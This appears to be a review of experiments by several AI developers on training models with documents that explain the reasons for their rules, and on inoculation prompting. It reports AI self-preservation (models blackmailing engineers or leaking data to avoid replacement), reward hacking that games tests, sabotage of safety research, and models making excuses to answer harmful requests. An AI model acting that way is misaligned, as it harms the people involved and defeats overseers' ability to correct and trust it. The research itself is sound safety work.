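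## Developers' trials of teaching models the reasons for a rule

Preventing a wrong concept may be easier than correcting it and then checking that it is gone. Several AI companies have tried to influence what a model learns from its training examples by also teaching it the reasons behind them. Anthropic reports large improvements that lasted through further training, whereas OpenAI found that the effects of a related method mostly faded.

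### One set of examples, two values

Developers often write a spec, a document that describes how their model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. They then fine-tune the model on conversations that follow the spec. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between pretraining and this fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict machine-written documents that discuss the spec and the reasons for it. The technique is much the same as synthetic document fine-tuning.

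Suppose a developer wants a model to prefer affordable things, but has only conversations in which an assistant prefers cream cheese to Brie. The assistant might like affordable things, American things, or just cream cheese. The examples fit all three explanations equally well, so by the likelihood argument, which one the model adopts depends on what it learned earlier.

Li and colleagues trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences. One copy's documents cited affordability and the other's cited pro-American values. They then fine-tuned both copies identically on the cheese conversations. Afterwards, the affordability copy preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations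 showed these values less strongly.

Documents that praise American values might make a model more pro-American whatever it learns about cheese. To separate the two effects, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and calculated what the combination adds. If T is how often a model expresses the value, this is

$$T(\text{both}) - T(\text{cheese only}) - T(\text{documents only}) + T(\text{neither})$$

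In a made-up example, a model might give pro-American answers 40% of the time with neither kind of training, 42% with cheese only, 55% with documents only and 57% with both. Combining the two would then have no extra effect, because the 17-point gain is the sum of the separate gains of 2 and 15 points. In the actual experiment, the extra effect was clearly positive in six of twelve cases (six models, each with two values), marginally positive in one, and indistinguishable from zero in five. Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct some of the data and ran each condition once, so they have not refuted the original finding, but the effect seems to depend a good deal on the model.

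### Bare rules, more rules and reasons

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem. In a test like Sutradhar and Roger's email scenario, the model learns that its company may replace it and can try to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking data or endangering an employee. The spec for this experiment dealt with self-preservation and explained, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement.

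| Share of harmful actions | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on example conversations | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The example conversations were single questions and answers, with no emails to send and no threat of replacement, so the training carried over to a very different situation. Baines and colleagues got similar figures when they tested the published models. With Qwen3, however, the documents stopped making a difference once there were enough examples. After training on up to 80,000 example conversations with written reasoning, it rarely did harm with or without the documents. For that model, the documents may have mainly reduced the number of examples needed.

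Li and colleagues tested whether reasons matter by writing three specs with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one added detailed subrules of about the same total length as the reasons. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour, so part of the benefit probably comes from extra detail of any kind. The reasons did more than the subrules to prevent models from reinterpreting a rule to justify breaking it. In Qwen2.5, the rate of this error was 20% with only the rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons.

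Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found no such advantage. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on three constitutions that again shared five rules. The first gave no reason for the rules, and the second said only that the constitution assigns them. The third derived four of the rules from the fifth, loyalty to America. Under this constitution, for example, the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI.

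They then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for answering certain harmful requests. Afterwards, all three answered such requests about equally often. In 92% of their harmful answers, the models first argued that their rules did not apply, in one case because an improvised knife is "just a small weapon". A model that had never learned a constitution argued this way in only 34% of its harmful answers after the same reinforcement learning.

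This is a harsh test, because the reward directly favoured breaking the rules. The reason was also a poor one, since protecting America's reputation gives a model little ground for refusing a request that nobody will hear about. Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model on each constitution, so they could easily have missed a modest difference. Their result suggests that attaching an arbitrary reason to a rule helps little, though a reason that explains what is wrong with harm might help more.

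### Ethical deliberation in Claude's training

Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to stop this. The first was to fine-tune Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios much like the test, using only responses in which the assistant behaved well. The average rate of misaligned behaviour in three kinds of scenario fell only from 22% to 15%.

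They then generated new responses to such scenarios with extra instructions in the prompt, for instance to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception. They removed these instructions before training. The assistant again behaved well in every response, but more often discussed its values and why it was refusing the unethical option.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
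|---|---|---|
| None of the data below | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in scenarios like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical deliberation | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with ethical deliberation | about 85 million | about 1% |
| "Difficult advice" | 3 million | about 1% |

In the "difficult advice" conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. One user, a security architect for a power grid, asks how much authority automated defences should have to act without human approval. Claude sets out the considerations but says the people responsible should decide. Training on this small dataset worked as well as training on one 28 times its size that closely resembled the test, and led to better results on a broader assessment of the model's behaviour. The difference from the first attempt resembles that between students who can solve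 only a problem they have practised and those who can use the idea elsewhere.

The most important step in making the dataset was the last, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. Without this step, the rate was 19%. This shows that the content of the answers matters a lot, but it doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons, because the rewriting could also have changed the advice. The earlier comparison has a similar problem, because the extra instructions asked for honesty and deference to people as well as reflection. A cleaner experiment would keep the advice the same and remove only the explanation, as the better trials of refutation texts remove only the refutation.

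Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. With a large, well-made set of these texts, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. To see whether such gains last, they applied reinforcement learning to versions of a smaller Claude model that had and had not been trained on the constitution documents. The versions trained on the documents improved further and still behaved better than the others.

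The reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, so the results do not show that the gains would persist if rewards favoured the opposite behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that encourage cheating.

### Changing what a rewarded act means

When training tasks do encourage cheating, a developer can keep the rewards the same and change the instructions. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score without doing the task, for example by making its program quit before any test can fail. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes a November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which models that learned to reward hack became misaligned more generally, and some sabotaged safety research. When the training prompt presented hacking as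 acceptable, the models still hacked and earned the reward for it, but they did not become broadly misaligned.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler example of this technique, which is called inoculation prompting. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, and it picked up both habits. When they instead put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and left it out of the test, the model answered in English but still often used capitals.

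Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training has less to change in the model as a whole. Consistent with this, Kutasov and colleagues report that training on very well-behaved answers reduced misalignment more when the preceding prompt told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. Good behaviour is more surprising after such a prompt, so training presumably had more to change.

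Jose and Stastny repeated the reward-hacking experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, using 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so the model could pass only by hacking. Some training prompts included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Models that learned to hack without such a sentence became more misaligned, while those trained with one ended up about as well behaved as models that never learned to hack. Jose and Stastny also note that Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, had earlier found no measurable benefit from such prompts in the models they tested.

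Tan and colleagues got similar protection from the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" when they fine-tuned models on insecure code and other narrow sets of examples. That prompt doesn't make the behaviour acceptable, so the sentence may not work by changing the model's concept of the act from cheating to following instructions. Both prompts account for the behaviour in a way that no longer applies once the prompt is gone, and this could be enough. The method also doesn't prevent all the unwanted learning, because a prompt such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment after inoculation.

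Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model the same message beforehand. They trained it on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model came to describe hacking favourably, kept this view when challenged, and approved more of its own hacks. But once it learned to hack, it became more misaligned, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models never trained on the documents.

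Other documents worked as intended. They described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, a link the model did not already make. When the model learned to hack, it also began to judge actions by their consequences more often when answering ethical questions. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one. This agrees with the prediction that well-connected beliefs resist change, though one example of each kind is weak evidence. Timing could also explain why the sentence worked and the first documents did not, because the sentence was present whenever the model earned a reward for hacking.

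### OpenAI's negative result

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an experiment on a model similar in size to o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. Korbak, Raymond and colleagues trained one version of the model on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which fictional AIs face a choice and act well, and a second version on the same number of documents in which the AIs act badly. A third version received no extra documents. The documents included the AI's reasons for avoiding the alternative.

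The researchers then gave all three versions reasoning training, using supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other questions. They left out safety training because it could have hidden or exaggerated the effect of the documents. They then ran three groups of tests, each less like the documents than the one before.

On multiple-choice questions about fictional AIs, the versions ranked as expected, with the one trained on documents about good AIs first and the one trained on documents about bad AIs last. The gaps were smaller than in earlier work by Tice and colleagues, who had created the documents, and smaller still on questions drawn from an AI safety textbook.

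The second group had seven tests of the model's answers in conversation, including one based on real ChatGPT conversations that tend to elicit deception. On five, the versions trained on good and bad AIs scored about the same. The version trained on good AIs did better in a blackmail scenario, but the one trained on bad AIs did better on a test of concern for human well-being. On tests where the model acts as an agent, such as programming tasks that it can pass only by cheating, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

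Oddly, both sets of documents seemed to help in conversation, where the two versions trained on them scored at least as well as the third on every test. The researchers suggest that training on documents about AI misbehaviour, whether or not the AI in them resists it, makes the subject more prominent to the model. If so, some of the gains in other trials may have little to do with the reasons in the documents. Kutasov and colleagues can't rule this out, because they compared their documents only with no documents.

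The researchers acknowledge that they tried only one kind of document and that 340 million tokens may be too few. They also did not combine the documents with fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, although Li and colleagues later found that the two work much better together.

### A follow-up on Gemini 3 Flash

In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026) of Google DeepMind tried to give Gemini 3 Flash a list of good traits, using both documents and example conversations. They ran four safety tests that differed from the training conversations. In one, the model plays a therapist while another model poses as a client and presses it to confirm a delusion.

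Fine-tuning on the conversations improved results on all four tests, though sometimes only mildly. The documents helped on most of the tests and often added to the effect of the conversations. But the researchers spent weeks without seeing any benefit from documents, and their early attempts often damaged the model's other abilities. They had more success when they started from a model that had not yet learned to chat, wrote documents that made clear why each action showed a trait, and described how to balance the traits against each other. They did not test these changes separately, so it is unclear which ones mattered.

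Some training taught models a broader lesson than the developers wanted. The developers wrote conversations in which the assistant asks for clarification when a request is unclear, and the model began asking for clarification even of "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable, but the set was as consistent with "always ask" as with "ask when the request is unclear". Liu and colleagues had the same problem when they taught models algebra mistakes, and solved it by including examples where the rule does not apply.

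What the model said about values also changed before its behaviour did. When asked what values matter, early versions trained on documents could name more of the intended traits, but they did not reliably show them in conversation.

### Why the results differ

| Trial | Documents | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The model's own rules, with reasons | Conversations that follow the rules | Large improvement on one kind of test |
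| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution and stories about good AIs | General conversations, then rewards for harmless behaviour | Large improvement that lasted |
| OpenAI | Fiction about AIs in general | Mathematics, programming and reasoning | Little difference on realistic tests |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini's traits, with reasons | Conversations that show the traits | Improvement on most tests |

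The most plausible explanation for the difference is the training that followed the documents. OpenAI trained its model on problems where good conduct rarely mattered, whereas the other developers mostly used training that supported the documents. But later training can't fully explain the difference, because Kutasov and colleagues' documents reduced blackmail even when only general conversations followed. The type of document doesn't fully explain it either, since stories about fictional AIs helped Claude.

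The results also conflict less than they seem to. Both Li and colleagues and Kutasov and colleagues relied heavily on scenarios in which an AI faces replacement or can blackmail someone. OpenAI's documents about good AIs also helped in its blackmail scenario. If OpenAI had run only that test, its result would have looked much more positive.

Baines and colleagues tested the effect of later training by varying it while keeping the documents the same. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on documents about an invented world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages, following a charter meant to share work fairly. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the right crew under the charter was also the cheapest. In new cases where following the charter meant choosing a more expensive crew, the model did so 90% of the time. When they changed 164 of the examples (2%) so that the clerk violated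 the charter to choose a cheaper crew, that rate fell to 13%.

An ideal reasoner might well have switched too, because "choose the cheapest" fits all 8,192 of the altered examples, while the charter fits only 8,028. The documents influenced which motive the model learned only when the examples fit both. This is still a serious practical problem, since real training data contains mistakes and some real rewards favour cutting corners.

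Training on documents can reduce the effect of such examples. Baines and colleagues repeated the email experiment on Qwen2.5 and reversed 2% of the example responses. Harmful behaviour rose from 6% to 31% in the model trained on Li and colleagues' documents, but reached 65% without them. When 20% of the responses were reversed, the model trained on the documents returned to its original rate of 67%.

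The documents' effect also depended on the training method. In a Gemma 4 model trained on examples that fitted both motives, the documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it often considered the charter's rules, and sometimes quoted them, before choosing the cheapest crew anyway. These results support OpenAI's finding that reinforcement learning can undo what a model learned from documents.

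### A concept, a value or a self-description?

These trials could have changed how a model classifies actions, what it prefers to do, or only how it describes itself. In the cheese experiment, Llama could presumably already identify which things are affordable and which are American. The documents changed which of these concepts guided its choices, and that looks more like a change in values than in concepts.

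The blackmail cases also look more like a problem of values than of concepts. Kutasov and colleagues quote a response in which a model acknowledges that its plan "could be considered blackmail" but goes ahead, saying that its assigned goal matters more. After the difficult-advice training, a model rejects the same plan as a betrayal of basic ethical principles. A model's stated reasons are weak evidence of what drives it, but neither response shows confusion about what blackmail is.

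Several results suggest that these models had learned what a certain character believes without always acting as that character. Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to misbehave when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this gap. Baines and colleagues' clerk kept endorsing the charter in conversation after it had mostly stopped following it.

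Khursheed and colleagues' "small weapon" case is harder to classify. The model may have narrowed its concept of serious harm, or it may have kept the concept and learned to make excuses. Researchers could test which happened by giving the model the same request in three settings. The model would judge whether another AI should have answered the request, respond to the request after a trustworthy instruction had stated that it counts as serious harm, and predict what an AI with the model's own name would do.

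| If training changed only the model's... | Judging another AI | Acting when told how the case is classified | Predicting what its namesake would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Changes | Stays the same | Changes where the classification matters |
| Value | Stays the same | Changes | May change |
| Self-description | Stays the same | Stays the same | Changes |

If the model had only narrowed its concept, it would excuse another AI for answering, but would itself refuse once told that the request counts as serious harm. If it were making excuses, it would criticise the other AI and still answer. Researchers would need many cases, including some where the intended concept and cruder alternatives lead to different judgements, and would need to repeat the tests under other names. They should also repeat them after further training that rewards something else, because Baines and colleagues'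 clerk could still pass a test of self-description after its choices had changed.
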